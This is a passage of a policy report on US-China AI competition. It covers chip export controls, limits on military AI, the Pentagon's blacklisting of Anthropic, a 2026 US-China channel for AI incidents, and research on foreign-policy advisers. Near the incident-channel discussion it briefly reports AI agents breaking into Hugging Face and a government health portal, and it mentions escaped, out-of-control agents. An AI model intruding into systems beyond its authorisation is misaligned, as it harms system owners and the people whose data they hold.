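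Treasury officials seem to have thought most about negotiating with China over AI. They argued that the United States would have more leverage in such talks if China kept relying on American technology. The NSC staff kept their plans secret, partly so that Beijing wouldn't learn how far they meant to go. Sullivan's private channel to China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, where he could explain the policy at length, didn't open until May 2023. So the controls may have bought time for rules, but there is little evidence that this was their designers' main purpose.

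### Would they have happened anyway?

The United States had been restricting chip sales to China for years before anyone from CSET worked in the White House. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centers. In 2019 the Trump administration barred the telecommunications company Huawei from buying American technology without a license. This did little at first, because many American companies said that goods they shipped from other countries weren't American exports. So in 2020 the administration invoked the foreign direct product rule, which stopped Taiwanese factories from making Huawei's chips. It also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced chipmaking machines.

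Estevez describes the Biden controls as a continuation of this work, and TIME says that Biden intensified a policy begun under Trump. Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), compare the controls with CoCom, the system through which the United States and its allies kept strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. They also quote press reports that described the two presidents' measures in similar terms, calling Trump's a "lethal blow" to Huawei and Biden's a "painful blow" to China's chip industry.

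Even the breadth of the 2022 rule has an explanation that doesn't involve AGI. According to CSIS, the 2015 ban failed because the Chinese military bought Intel's processors through shell companies and kept building supercomputers with them. China also has a policy of making civilian technology available to its armed forces. An official who wanted only to keep chips from the Chinese military could reasonably conclude that the United States had to stop selling them to everyone in China. Estevez had spent his career buying equipment for the Pentagon, and he says American forces should never be in "a fair fight". He compares access to the best chips to better radar, and never mentions AGI in the interview.

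The Huawei precedent doesn't fully explain the 2022 controls. Trump's officials targeted particular companies, and according to Lawfare they still gave Huawei and SMIC licenses for some older consumer technology. Biden's officials targeted the whole country, singled out the chips most useful for training large AI models, and made refusal the default for license applications. Rivalry with China would very probably have led to tighter controls on Huawei and on chipmaking equipment whoever worked at the NSC. A ban on selling AI chips to all of China in 2022 was less certain. Matheny, Chhabra and their colleagues probably made it come sooner and go further, which counts as amplifying the race in the sense used here. But this is an inference from their earlier papers and from other officials' recollections, and only Matheny is plainly on record as fearing an AI catastrophe.

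The government could help settle the matter by releasing the 2021 strategy paper. If the paper focused on the danger of AGI in Chinese hands, Davis would look right. If it focused on missiles and the Chinese army, ordinary rivalry would be the better explanation. The comparison with arms control would be much more convincing if the paper set out which rules the United States meant to write with the extra time, or what American officials might offer Beijing. Drafts and memos could also show whether the CSET alumni or the Pentagon first asked for limits on the speed of connections between chips.

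Neither ChatGPT nor tensions over Taiwan in August 2022 could have caused the plan, because it existed before both. That month, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan and China responded with large military exercises. One official told Carnegie that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger", but Biden had already approved the controls by then.

The reasons officials gave in public are the least useful evidence of their motives. Export controls need a justification in national security or foreign policy, so officials would have cited military uses whatever they privately feared. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, told The Wire China that the military rationale is "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He thinks the controls are really about economic competition. But he didn't work on the Biden rules, and his guess about the motives behind them is no better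 documented than Davis's.

### How China responded

Triolo blames the controls for China's restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths, which foreign factories need for electric cars and electronics. Estevez says China restricted rare earths because of Trump's tariffs, and that Beijing would have retaliated at the time of the chip rules if it had wanted to. He is probably right about rare earths. But in December 2024, one day after the Biden administration tightened the chip rules, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making semiconductors. Estevez also says he and his colleagues considered the likely retaliation before every major rule, so they accepted this risk knowingly.

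The controls may also have encouraged China to make its own chips, as the Treasury had predicted. Triolo reports that even Eric Schmidt, whose commission on AI had recommended export controls, now basically admits that they sped up Chinese progress. But Beijing wanted its own chips long before the controls. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* notes that China announced more than $100 billion in chip subsidies in 2014 and made replacing imports a formal goal in 2015. The controls probably added urgency, and they gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy from Nvidia. By 2026, according to Brookings, the Chinese company Zhipu had a capable AI model that relied entirely on domestic chips. Estevez replies that Chinese developers have to link together worse chips, which costs more and uses more power.

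Relations between the two governments also suffered. Carnegie reports that Beijing became convinced that Washington was waging an all-out campaign against China's economic development. Friction over the controls was one reason Sullivan's channel took so long to open. After it opened, however, China reacted comparatively mildly to further restrictions in 2023 and 2024. Carnegie cautions that Beijing was also responding to domestic pressures.

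Triolo's most serious charge for anyone worried about AI safety, that American policy has blocked progress toward international safety rules, is too strong. China took part in the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, a year after the controls began, and Triolo himself says the Bletchley process made a lot of progress in its first 18 months. He has better evidence for a smaller harm. Washington blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organizations, which made it harder for them to attend international conferences.

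He also worries that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where the best AI chips are made, if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about data centers. Nobody can safely test his prediction, but it follows from the same belief about AGI that some American officials have used to defend the controls.

### Loosening the controls

Under Trump, AI policy passed to people such as David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who wanted American technology in use everywhere. Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. In May 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded the diffusion rule, five days after Sacks wrote that it had to go "TO WIN THE AI RACE". The administration had blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with Biden's rules, but it allowed them again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December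 Trump said he would approve sales of the H200, which Estevez calls several times better than the limit he and his colleagues had set.

Officials who doubted AGI loosened the controls, but they had other reasons to do so, so this doesn't show that belief in AGI had kept the controls in place. Phenomenal World reports that Trump dropped the H20 ban only after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied him personally. Sam Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, says that the administration sought a truce over technology because China's limits on rare earths had frightened it. Trump had also closed the NSC technology office that designed the controls. A former official told The Wire China, "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists." Trump's first administration had restricted chips without any apparent belief that AGI was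 near. So officials don't need that belief to impose controls, though it may give them a reason to keep controls whose drawbacks have grown.

Sullivan called the H200 decision "nuts". In a January 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, he and Tal Feldman argued that much depends on whether AI will accelerate toward superintelligence or level off for a long time. If superintelligence is achievable, they wrote, it would be hard to copy quickly, and with China racing at full speed, the United States should make the controls as tight as it can enforce. In February 2026, Brookings accepted their framing but argued that AI progress had leveled off and that future gains would come from useful applications. In that case, strict controls would make American companies lose part of the world's largest chip market to increasingly capable Chinese chips.

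The claim that progress had leveled off was doubtful when Brookings published it and looks even more doubtful now, because AI models have kept improving quickly. Bresnick thinks the administration may be giving up a lasting technological advantage for a brief calm in relations with Beijing, an objection that doesn't depend on superintelligence. When Trump suggested in 2025 that Nvidia might sell China a weakened version of a newer chip, the B300, Khan replied that Chinese companies could make up for the weakness by buying more chips.

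The Brookings argument also works only against people who defend the controls as a way to reach superintelligence first. Estevez wants to keep them because he expects AI to make armies faster and better supplied, a reason that would hold even if AGI never arrived.

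## Where have officials restrained military AI or kept talks with China open?

Some of the officials behind the chip controls also worked on limits to military AI and on talks with China about its dangers. Tarun Chhabra, who brought the departments together behind the controls, led the American delegation to the first government talks with China on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Work like this could support the view that safety-minded officials calm the race, though much of it came from arms controllers and Pentagon staff who would probably have done it anyway, and the Trump administration has undone some of it.

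### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

Since 2012, the Pentagon has had a rule, Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further orders once someone has switched them on. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If the Army wanted a drone that hunts enemy soldiers by itself, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve it before formal development. Three officials of the same rank would have to approve it again before troops could use it.

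The directive doesn't ban any weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023). The 2023 version also added exemptions. A weapon that defends an unmanned vehicle needs no senior review, as long as a person supervises it and it fires at equipment, not people. Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies, which could now have an automatic cannon for self-defense. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fire at them, though tanks usually have people inside.

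The directive also doesn't apply to cyber weapons, so it wouldn't require a review of an AI agent that broke into foreign networks on its own. People who fear an AI catastrophe might worry more about this gap.

It is hard to show that the rule has changed what the Pentagon builds. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet required the senior review, and by 2023 the department wouldn't discuss specific weapons. The rule may have discouraged people from proposing such weapons, because, as Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense, the old version didn't explain how to get one reviewed. If so, the revision weakened this effect by adding a flowchart and a working group to help applicants. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to give commanders permission to go ahead. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that it did not radically change the old policy and called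 it an inadequate response to the risks.

Scharre comes closest to being a safety-minded insider here. He led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 version of the directive, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*. He had left government by the time he wrote *Killer Apps*, the 2019 article against the arms race narrative. The 2023 revision had less to do with anyone's fears. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, said the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and he called the changes "relatively minor".

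Bigo thinks this kind of routine matters more than speeches. The directive was still in force in June 2026, after three changes of president.

Three weeks after the Pentagon reissued the directive, the State Department asked other countries to accept similar principles in a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Governments that endorse it promise to test military AI, review its legality, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and make sure people can switch it off. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary for arms control, presented the declaration. She had spent much of her career on arms control and preventing the spread of dangerous weapons.

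More than fifty countries have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not, and it isn't binding. The first draft included a call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left that out. The United States gave up little by signing, since its own forces already had rules like the declaration's. The declaration may help allies avoid accidents with military AI, but it can't do much about a race with a country that hasn't joined.

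### The Biden administration's talks with Beijing

Biden and Xi approved talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four people who attended the first round, in Geneva. They said a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an academic worry and soon turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

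The chip controls, which Chhabra had helped design, hindered the talks. Another head of delegation would have heard the same complaint, because the controls were American policy. But the meeting suggests that trying to restrain China makes it harder for the same officials to reassure it.

The Americans disagree about whether the Chinese were sincere. Sullivan thinks they were, because he believes Beijing is less focused on AGI than Washington. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks.

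Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, give some support to Remler's second doubt. They collected public statements from both countries, including one by scientists at Peking University that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. In another, China's standards committee for information security told AI providers to be cautious with models that could deceive people or copy themselves. Wasil and Durgin were looking for statements of this kind, so their collection can't show how common such views were, but it shows that some people who advised or worked for the Chinese state knew the arguments. The diplomats in Geneva may have disagreed with the arguments or thought chips were more urgent.

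At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles, and a false alarm from such a system could mislead the leader making that decision. The Los Angeles Times's description of the statement as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control is therefore too broad.

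The statement didn't provide for inspections. American policy had already required a human in the loop for such decisions since at least 2022, and neither government had announced plans to let an AI launch nuclear weapons. The statement therefore probably didn't stop anything under way. Sullivan valued it mainly as a precedent, "a breaking of the seal", which showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI.

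Days before leaving office in January 2025, Sullivan told Axios that AI could lead to catastrophe and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He is a safety-minded insider by this report's definition, and he was one of the officials who approved the plan for the chip controls. He says he told Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but "they didn't seem particularly interested in it".

### The 2024 memorandum on AI and national security

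In October 2024 Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, the first presidential policy on AI for all the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It ordered them to adopt advanced AI faster. An accompanying framework barred them from using AI to track people solely because those people had exercised their constitutional rights. It also barred them from removing human involvement in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Intelligence analysts couldn't circulate a report based only on an AI's output without saying so.

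Biden's 2023 executive order had made Sullivan and the president's deputy chief of staff for policy responsible for the memorandum. Chhabra and Ben Buchanan were among the officials who worked on AI policy for them. But the prohibitions look more like the work of lawyers and civil liberties staff than of people afraid of losing control of AI. Most protect individuals from the government, and the nuclear one repeats earlier policy. The memorandum's plans for testing advanced models are closer to what AI safety researchers had asked for.

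When Sullivan presented the memorandum, he warned that the United States could lose its lead by using AI more slowly than its rivals. He also argued that clear rules would speed up adoption, because people hesitate to use a tool when they aren't sure what they may do with it. Klare had made much the same argument about the 2023 weapons directive. An intelligence officer who knows she may use a chatbot to translate intercepted messages, but not to pick out protesters, will probably start using it for translation sooner. The memorandum tempered the race by ruling out some uses and amplified it by speeding up the rest. Nobody has published figures on how agencies used AI before and after the memorandum, so we can't tell which effect was larger.

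### What survived the change of president

On his third full day in office, Trump told officials to end Biden's AI regulations, but the 2024 memorandum stayed in force for another sixteen months. Meanwhile, the Pentagon changed its tone. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth presented military AI as an arms race that the fastest will win, and ranked slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He called for the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within thirty days of public release, and told officials to write a clause into AI contracts allowing the military "any lawful use" of what it buys.

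The Pentagon has also revised the military's official guide to choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the revision was approved in April 2026 without an announcement. Under current practice a person starts each action, but the new guide envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It frames military AI as a race by saying that fast wars and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems, though it also warns against relying on AI without human oversight. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

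Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on June 5, 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The new policy, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. It rescinds the old memorandum and "associated guidance", which would include the list of prohibited uses. The public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but a planned classified annex might.

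Commentators disagree about how much restraint is left. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first, and the privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), thinks the memorandum only pays lip service to civil liberties. Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), reads the memorandum as a turn toward caution, partly because he compares it with Trump's 2025 policies, which focused much more on removing rules. He is right that it requires testing, but he makes too much of the ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", since agencies were already forbidden to do anything unlawful.

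The new memorandum keeps some of the language of AI safety. It requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and tells agencies to fund research on how to make it so. These requirements may have survived because they don't slow anyone down much and because commanders want weapons that obey them, regardless of any concern about existential risk. Sasha Baker, who held senior policy posts in Biden's Pentagon before joining OpenAI, told the Freeman Spogli Institute that her conversations with the government about risk had changed little between administrations. She mostly uses "safety" to mean protection from cyberattacks and from biological and other weapons, which security officials already considered their responsibility.

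The principle of human control over nuclear weapons is in law as well as in the memorandum. In December 2024 Congress wrote into the annual defense law that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A president cannot repeal that law alone.

Other limits survive in a weaker form. The Department of Homeland Security still forbids its officers to arrest people on the basis of AI output alone. But its chief AI officer can now allow prohibited uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, if the exception is legal and the chief AI officer documents the reasons. Directive 3000.09 may change as well. Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon ninety days, until early September 2026, to update it and asked for a review every year after that. Annual reviews would make it easier for future officials to tighten or loosen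 the rule.

### Why did the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic?

The sharpest dispute over limits on military AI since Trump's return has been between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on classified networks and was used in military operations against Iran. In contract negotiations in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its products for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which summarizes reporting by The New York Times, says that Anthropic had started with 25 pages of restrictions. When the company wouldn't drop the last two, Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", which Klare says essentially barred it from federal contracts.

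Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The condition on surveillance addresses gaps in the law. A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes protects people only as far as the law does, and much surveillance law was written before a machine could read everyone's messages.

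Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. There is a good argument for this. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove the head of a private company. A general also needs to know that a supplier won't switch off a system during a battle. In his June memorandum, Trump tells agencies to make sure that no company has this power. But this doesn't mean Anthropic's two conditions were bad policy. The Pentagon says that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself, so the second condition would have restricted it little at the time. The condition would have mattered more if the military had moved toward the systems in its new targeting guide.

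The ban was hard to apply. In mid-July 2026 the Air Force ordered major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software in weapons and control systems by September 1. About a month later it told them they didn't have to do so immediately because the matter was before the courts. By October 1 a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

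The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, kept testing Anthropic's model Mythos, which is very good at finding weaknesses in software. The agency was using it to test American military networks and to look for ways into networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. NSA officials argued inside the government that losing Mythos would make it much harder to find and fix weaknesses in American military systems. A senior official who had recently left said that giving it up would be like "unilateral disarmament".

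The officials defended Anthropic's product because it was useful against rivals, and the former official used Cold War language to do so. Neither argument concerned the company's conditions. Some of their colleagues may have privately agreed with Amodei about autonomous weapons, but the arguments reported in the press were about American strength.

The dispute is therefore poor evidence that safety-minded insiders restrain the Pentagon. An outside company tried to do so through a contract. Chhabra now runs Anthropic's national security policy and may have influenced its position, but only after leaving government. He doesn't oppose military AI, and told the Freeman Spogli Institute that AI could help American commanders see the battlefield more clearly than their adversaries do. On the same podcast he recommended *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a race with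 China can end in human extinction. His recommendation is further evidence that he now takes such risks seriously.

### The 2026 channel for AI incidents

Sullivan's advice to keep talking to Beijing had no visible effect for more than a year. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm in Washington and Beijing led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. Few people expected much from the discussions. Aalok Mehta of CSIS said at the time that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks on AI with China, because they believed the winner of the race would take everything.

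Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to have done the most to get an agreement. The Greek trade publication InfoCom (2026) reports that he focused on the channel in meetings with Chinese officials before Xi's visit to Washington in September. According to Arab48 (2026), he also said before the visit that the two sides had discussed a formal way to warn each other about out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

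Trump and Xi announced the result on September 25. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts, which are nearly identical. Both describe a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. The main difference is that the White House says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese State Council says "AI".

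Bessent managed hedge funds before he joined the government and has no public history of concern about AI catastrophe, so he doesn't count as a safety-minded insider. Under Biden, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department handled AI talks with China.

People who worried about AI still contributed something. Biden's officials had proposed an emergency channel in 2023, so the idea was available when Trump's officials wanted one. Anthropic, whose founders feared AI, built Mythos, the model that caused the alarm, and publicized its dangers. But the timing suggests that Mythos changed minds in the White House after Sullivan's advice had failed to do so.

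Nobody has said exactly when either country would have to use the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo suggests that it should cover an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. This had already happened in the United States that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Without such a requirement, Washington might not learn about an escaped agent until the press reported it, when Beijing would learn about it too.

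In a speech that the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported on November 11 in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This resembles the sharing of safety research that Rendall and colleagues recommended. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

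Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that US-China relations now allow. China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, which makes it hard to agree on anything that would slow both countries down. The agreement doesn't require either country to build less, but a working channel could keep an accident from turning into a war while the race continues.

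The Pentagon hasn't slowed down. Five days after the summit, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, saying that the pace of war was changing faster than the process to support it (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). By early December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for starting the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

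## What does research on government advisers predict?

Nobody has measured the effect of safety-minded officials on AI policy, but political scientists have long studied the people who advise leaders on war and diplomacy. They have asked whether an adviser's own views affect what a government does, whether security agencies change the people who join them, and whether advice is more persuasive when it comes from someone expected to say the opposite.

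### Do advisers' own views change decisions?

Some theories of international relations imply that advisers have little influence because rivalry between great powers determines policy. Others focus on the leader, who picks the advisers and can ignore them. Lyndon Johnson, for example, excluded his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, from discussions of Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation.

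Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, tested these ideas on the records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They split the records into about 104,000 remarks by 1,134 people. Since they couldn't interview officials from the Truman administration, they estimated how hawkish each person was, meaning how willing to use force against adversaries, from Cold War surveys in which members of the foreign policy elite had answered fifteen questions about the use of force. They trained a computer model on the surveys to predict hawkish answers from party, education, military service and other background traits, then used it to score everyone in the meetings.

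The advantage of this method is that the scores don't depend on what people said in the meetings. But they are crude. Two Democratic lawyers of the same age with no military service would get the same score even if one was a pacifist.

The scores still predicted what advisers recommended. A participant at the 80th percentile for hawkishness was 72 percent more likely to call for force or another kind of confrontation than one at the 20th percentile. Presidents also seem to have wanted advice. In a sample of 258 meetings, they asked for information or opinions in about a third of their remarks. Participants disagreed with one another in 64 percent of the meetings.

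The presidents made 950 decisions about adversaries in these meetings, and 702 of them were hostile, from threats to the use of force. Jost and colleagues averaged the advisers' scores at each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more. Their model predicts about 0.14 hostile decisions per meeting with the most dovish group of advisers and 0.42, three times as many, with the most hawkish. The president's own score made almost no difference, though eight presidents are too few to show how much presidents matter.

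A single official would have a much smaller effect, because she can't turn the most dovish group into the most hawkish one. Suppose ten advisers speak equally often, and one is as hawkish as Admiral Arthur Radford, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Eisenhower and scores 0.72 on a hawkishness scale from 0 to 1. Replacing that adviser with someone who scores 0.42 would reduce the predicted number of hostile decisions by about 9 percent. If he had done half the talking and his replacement did the same, the reduction would be about 36 percent. Both estimates assume that the advisers' views caused the decisions.

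Hawkish advisers may not have influenced the president's decisions, because a president who already wanted a confrontation might have invited hawks to the meeting. Jost and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing meetings within the same administration and accounting for the subjects discussed. They also set aside the meeting data and found that the United States got into more military disputes per month when senior advisers were more hawkish. Hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them, so presidents didn't simply hire people who agreed with them. The argument that a president would have done the same thing with any advisers therefore looks weak, at least for Cold War foreign policy.

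Both sides of the dispute over safety-minded insiders assume that it matters who takes part in decisions, and this research supports that assumption. It doesn't show whether a safety-minded official would calm or strengthen the race. Two officials might fear runaway AI equally, but one who distrusts Beijing might count as a hawk and one who wants a treaty might count as a dove. An official's opinion of China may therefore predict her effect on the race better than her opinion of AI does.

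### What difference does the agency make?

Presidents considered using force on 61 recorded occasions between the Eisenhower and Carter administrations. The Pentagon's civilian leaders took the more aggressive position in 30 percent of these crises and the State Department did in 25 percent, while in nearly half there was no real difference. These records don't support the common expectation that Pentagon officials favor force and diplomats favor talks, which political scientists sum up as "where you stand depends on where you sit."

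The agencies differed more in what they talked about. State Department officials said more about a rival's politics, such as how secure its leaders were and how much its people would endure, while Pentagon officials said more about forces and weapons. Diplomats also used slightly more words that express uncertainty, such as "possibility" and "unpredictable". These made up about 5.6 percent of what they said, compared with 5.0 percent for other agencies. The gap widened when each department kept to its own specialty, probably because missiles are easier to observe than a leader's intentions.

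In the case of AI, this suggests that a safety-minded analyst at the Pentagon would probably spend most of her time on things people can count, such as chips and data centers, though working there wouldn't necessarily lead her to recommend tougher policies. Whether China is racing to AGI depends on what its leaders intend, which is a political question. Even if her evidence about Chinese data centers were excellent, her superiors might learn little from it about those intentions. If they heard only from her department, they might mistake China's ability to race for a decision to race.

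President Bush made a similar mistake before the Iraq War of 2003. He heard too little from the officials who knew most about Iraqi politics, and the hostility American troops met surprised him. *Leaders, Bureaucracy, and Miscalculation in International Crisis* compares countries around the world from 1946 to 2015 and finds that those where officials take part in the leader's decisions tend to do better in crises. So an insider who wanted to calm the race might do more good by getting a China specialist into the meeting than by giving her own opinion of Beijing.

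### Do groups correct one another?

Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne ran three large experiments to test whether groups correct their members' "hawkish biases," habits of thought that make conflict more likely. For instance, people tend to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and to think less of an offer when it comes from an enemy.

The groups were as biased as individuals, whether one member was in charge or all had an equal say. Diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones and were slightly more prone to disagreement. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Wayne says the research challenges the idea of groups as "a panacea for improving decision-making."

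Officials who think the United States is losing its lead in AI may accept dangers they would refuse if they thought it was comfortably ahead. They may also reject a limit on AI training because Beijing proposed it, even if they would have accepted the same limit from London. These experiments suggest that adding another person to the committee won't solve either problem by itself, since the new member probably thinks the same way.

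This doesn't conflict with what Jost and colleagues found, because hawks and doves can influence a decision in different directions and still share a bias that their discussion doesn't remove. A safety-minded official would need a specific remedy for that bias, such as asking her colleagues to judge a proposal before they learn which country made it.

### Does the job change the person?

*Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) is the best-known account of how security work affects a newcomer. In the mid-1980s, Carol Cohn attended a two-week summer program on nuclear weapons, where she listened to men calmly discuss nuclear war and kept asking herself, "How can they think this way?" She then accepted an offer to stay on at a university center on defense technology and arms control.

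Cohn learned to speak as the strategists did, calling dead civilians "collateral damage." When she asked questions in ordinary English, they treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. They took her seriously once she used their terms, but she couldn't use them to say what she thought. The language had no word for peace, and the closest term was "strategic stability," which describes a balance of weapons. As she became more fluent, she found it harder to express her own values and noticed that her thinking had begun to change too.

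A safety-minded official could have the same experience. The Pentagon already calls China its "pacing challenge," so a warning about Chinese AI will sound familiar there. But she might have to describe the fear that nobody can control a superintelligence as a concern about "reliability" or "assurance," which makes it sound like an ordinary equipment fault. Her memos might then be more hawkish than she is, and after a few years of writing them, she might come to agree with them. Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited*, describes Cohn's strategists as using euphemism to put off facing the deadly consequences of nuclear weapons, and talk of "reliability" could serve the same purpose for AI.

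Cohn's account makes this kind of change easier to believe, but she was one observer with no comparison group. She could also describe how the language had affected her and published a famous article criticizing it, so learning to talk like a strategist doesn't always make a person think like one.

Agencies may also be hawkish because they attract people who already were. Some of the differences exist before anyone starts work, although Didier Bigo's theory of security professionals emphasizes how the work changes people. *Late adolescents entering college intending a career as police officers* (Reny, Roman and colleagues, 2025) found that students who planned to join the police held more right-leaning views than their classmates before attending a police academy.

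A similar process may operate in Washington. Foreign policy experts at think tanks are 0.47 standard deviations more hawkish than professors of international affairs. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average think tank expert is more hawkish than about 68 percent of the professors. Think tank experts who work nearer Capitol Hill are more hawkish than those farther away, and professors who have worked for the federal government are more hawkish than those who haven't. The evidence seems to favor the explanation that hawkish people seek out power, though it can't rule out that power makes people hawkish.

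Military training doesn't erase people's earlier opinions either. *The moral foundations of restraint* finds that Democrats and Republicans in the American military differ on protecting civilians in war, and that this gap partly survives long exposure to military training, which includes the law of war. The example that superiors set may also matter. Inkstick's *How to Train Your Dragon Part I* points out that cadets may not absorb lessons about restraint if the officers teaching them won promotion without practicing it. An agency that tells its staff to worry about AI safety but promotes whoever deploys AI fastest would have the same problem.

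In practice, selection is very hard to tell apart from the effects of the job. A veteran who favors a large army may have formed that view in the army, or may have joined because of that view. LSE (2022) calls the two explanations "immensely difficult to disentangle" and describes an attempt to do so with two surveys of nearly 2,000 Americans each, about half of them veterans.

The Cold War meetings are little help in judging whether a dove in the Pentagon would gradually become a hawk. Jost and colleagues assume that advisers have stable views, and cite earlier research in which American officials stayed about as hawkish after the Cold War as they had been during it. But they scored each adviser's hawkishness mainly from facts such as party and education, which would stay the same even if the adviser's views changed.

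If selection explains most of the pattern, the safety-minded people who choose the Pentagon were probably already more hawkish than their friends, and those who want to calm the race could encourage different people to apply. If the job changes people, even a committed dove might become more hawkish, and she might do better to stay for two years than for ten. A fellowship that places AI specialists in government could help test these explanations by asking its fellows what they think about China before they start and again when they leave. It would also need to ask applicants who didn't get a place, since opinions about China have changed outside government too.

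### Does unexpected support persuade more?

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert explained why a sensible leader might want a biased adviser. In his model, a leader has to choose between two options without knowing which is better. An adviser knows more but can only recommend one or the other, because the leader has no time to study the details. If the adviser is biased toward the first option, he recommends it unless the evidence against it is strong. So the leader learns little when the adviser recommends the first option, but a great deal when the adviser recommends the second.

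A leader who already leans toward war may therefore do well to consult a hawk. A dove would advise against war in most cases, so his advice would rarely change the leader's mind. If even a hawk advises against it, the leader has good reason to reconsider.

The same reasoning applies to a politician deciding what to believe about AI. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the United States must race China to AGI. She asks a hawk, who would have a 95 percent chance of saying "yes" if the race were necessary and a 70 percent chance if it were not. She also considers asking a safety-minded expert, who is more reluctant to say "yes" and would have a 60 percent chance of doing so if the race were necessary and a 20 percent chance if it were not.

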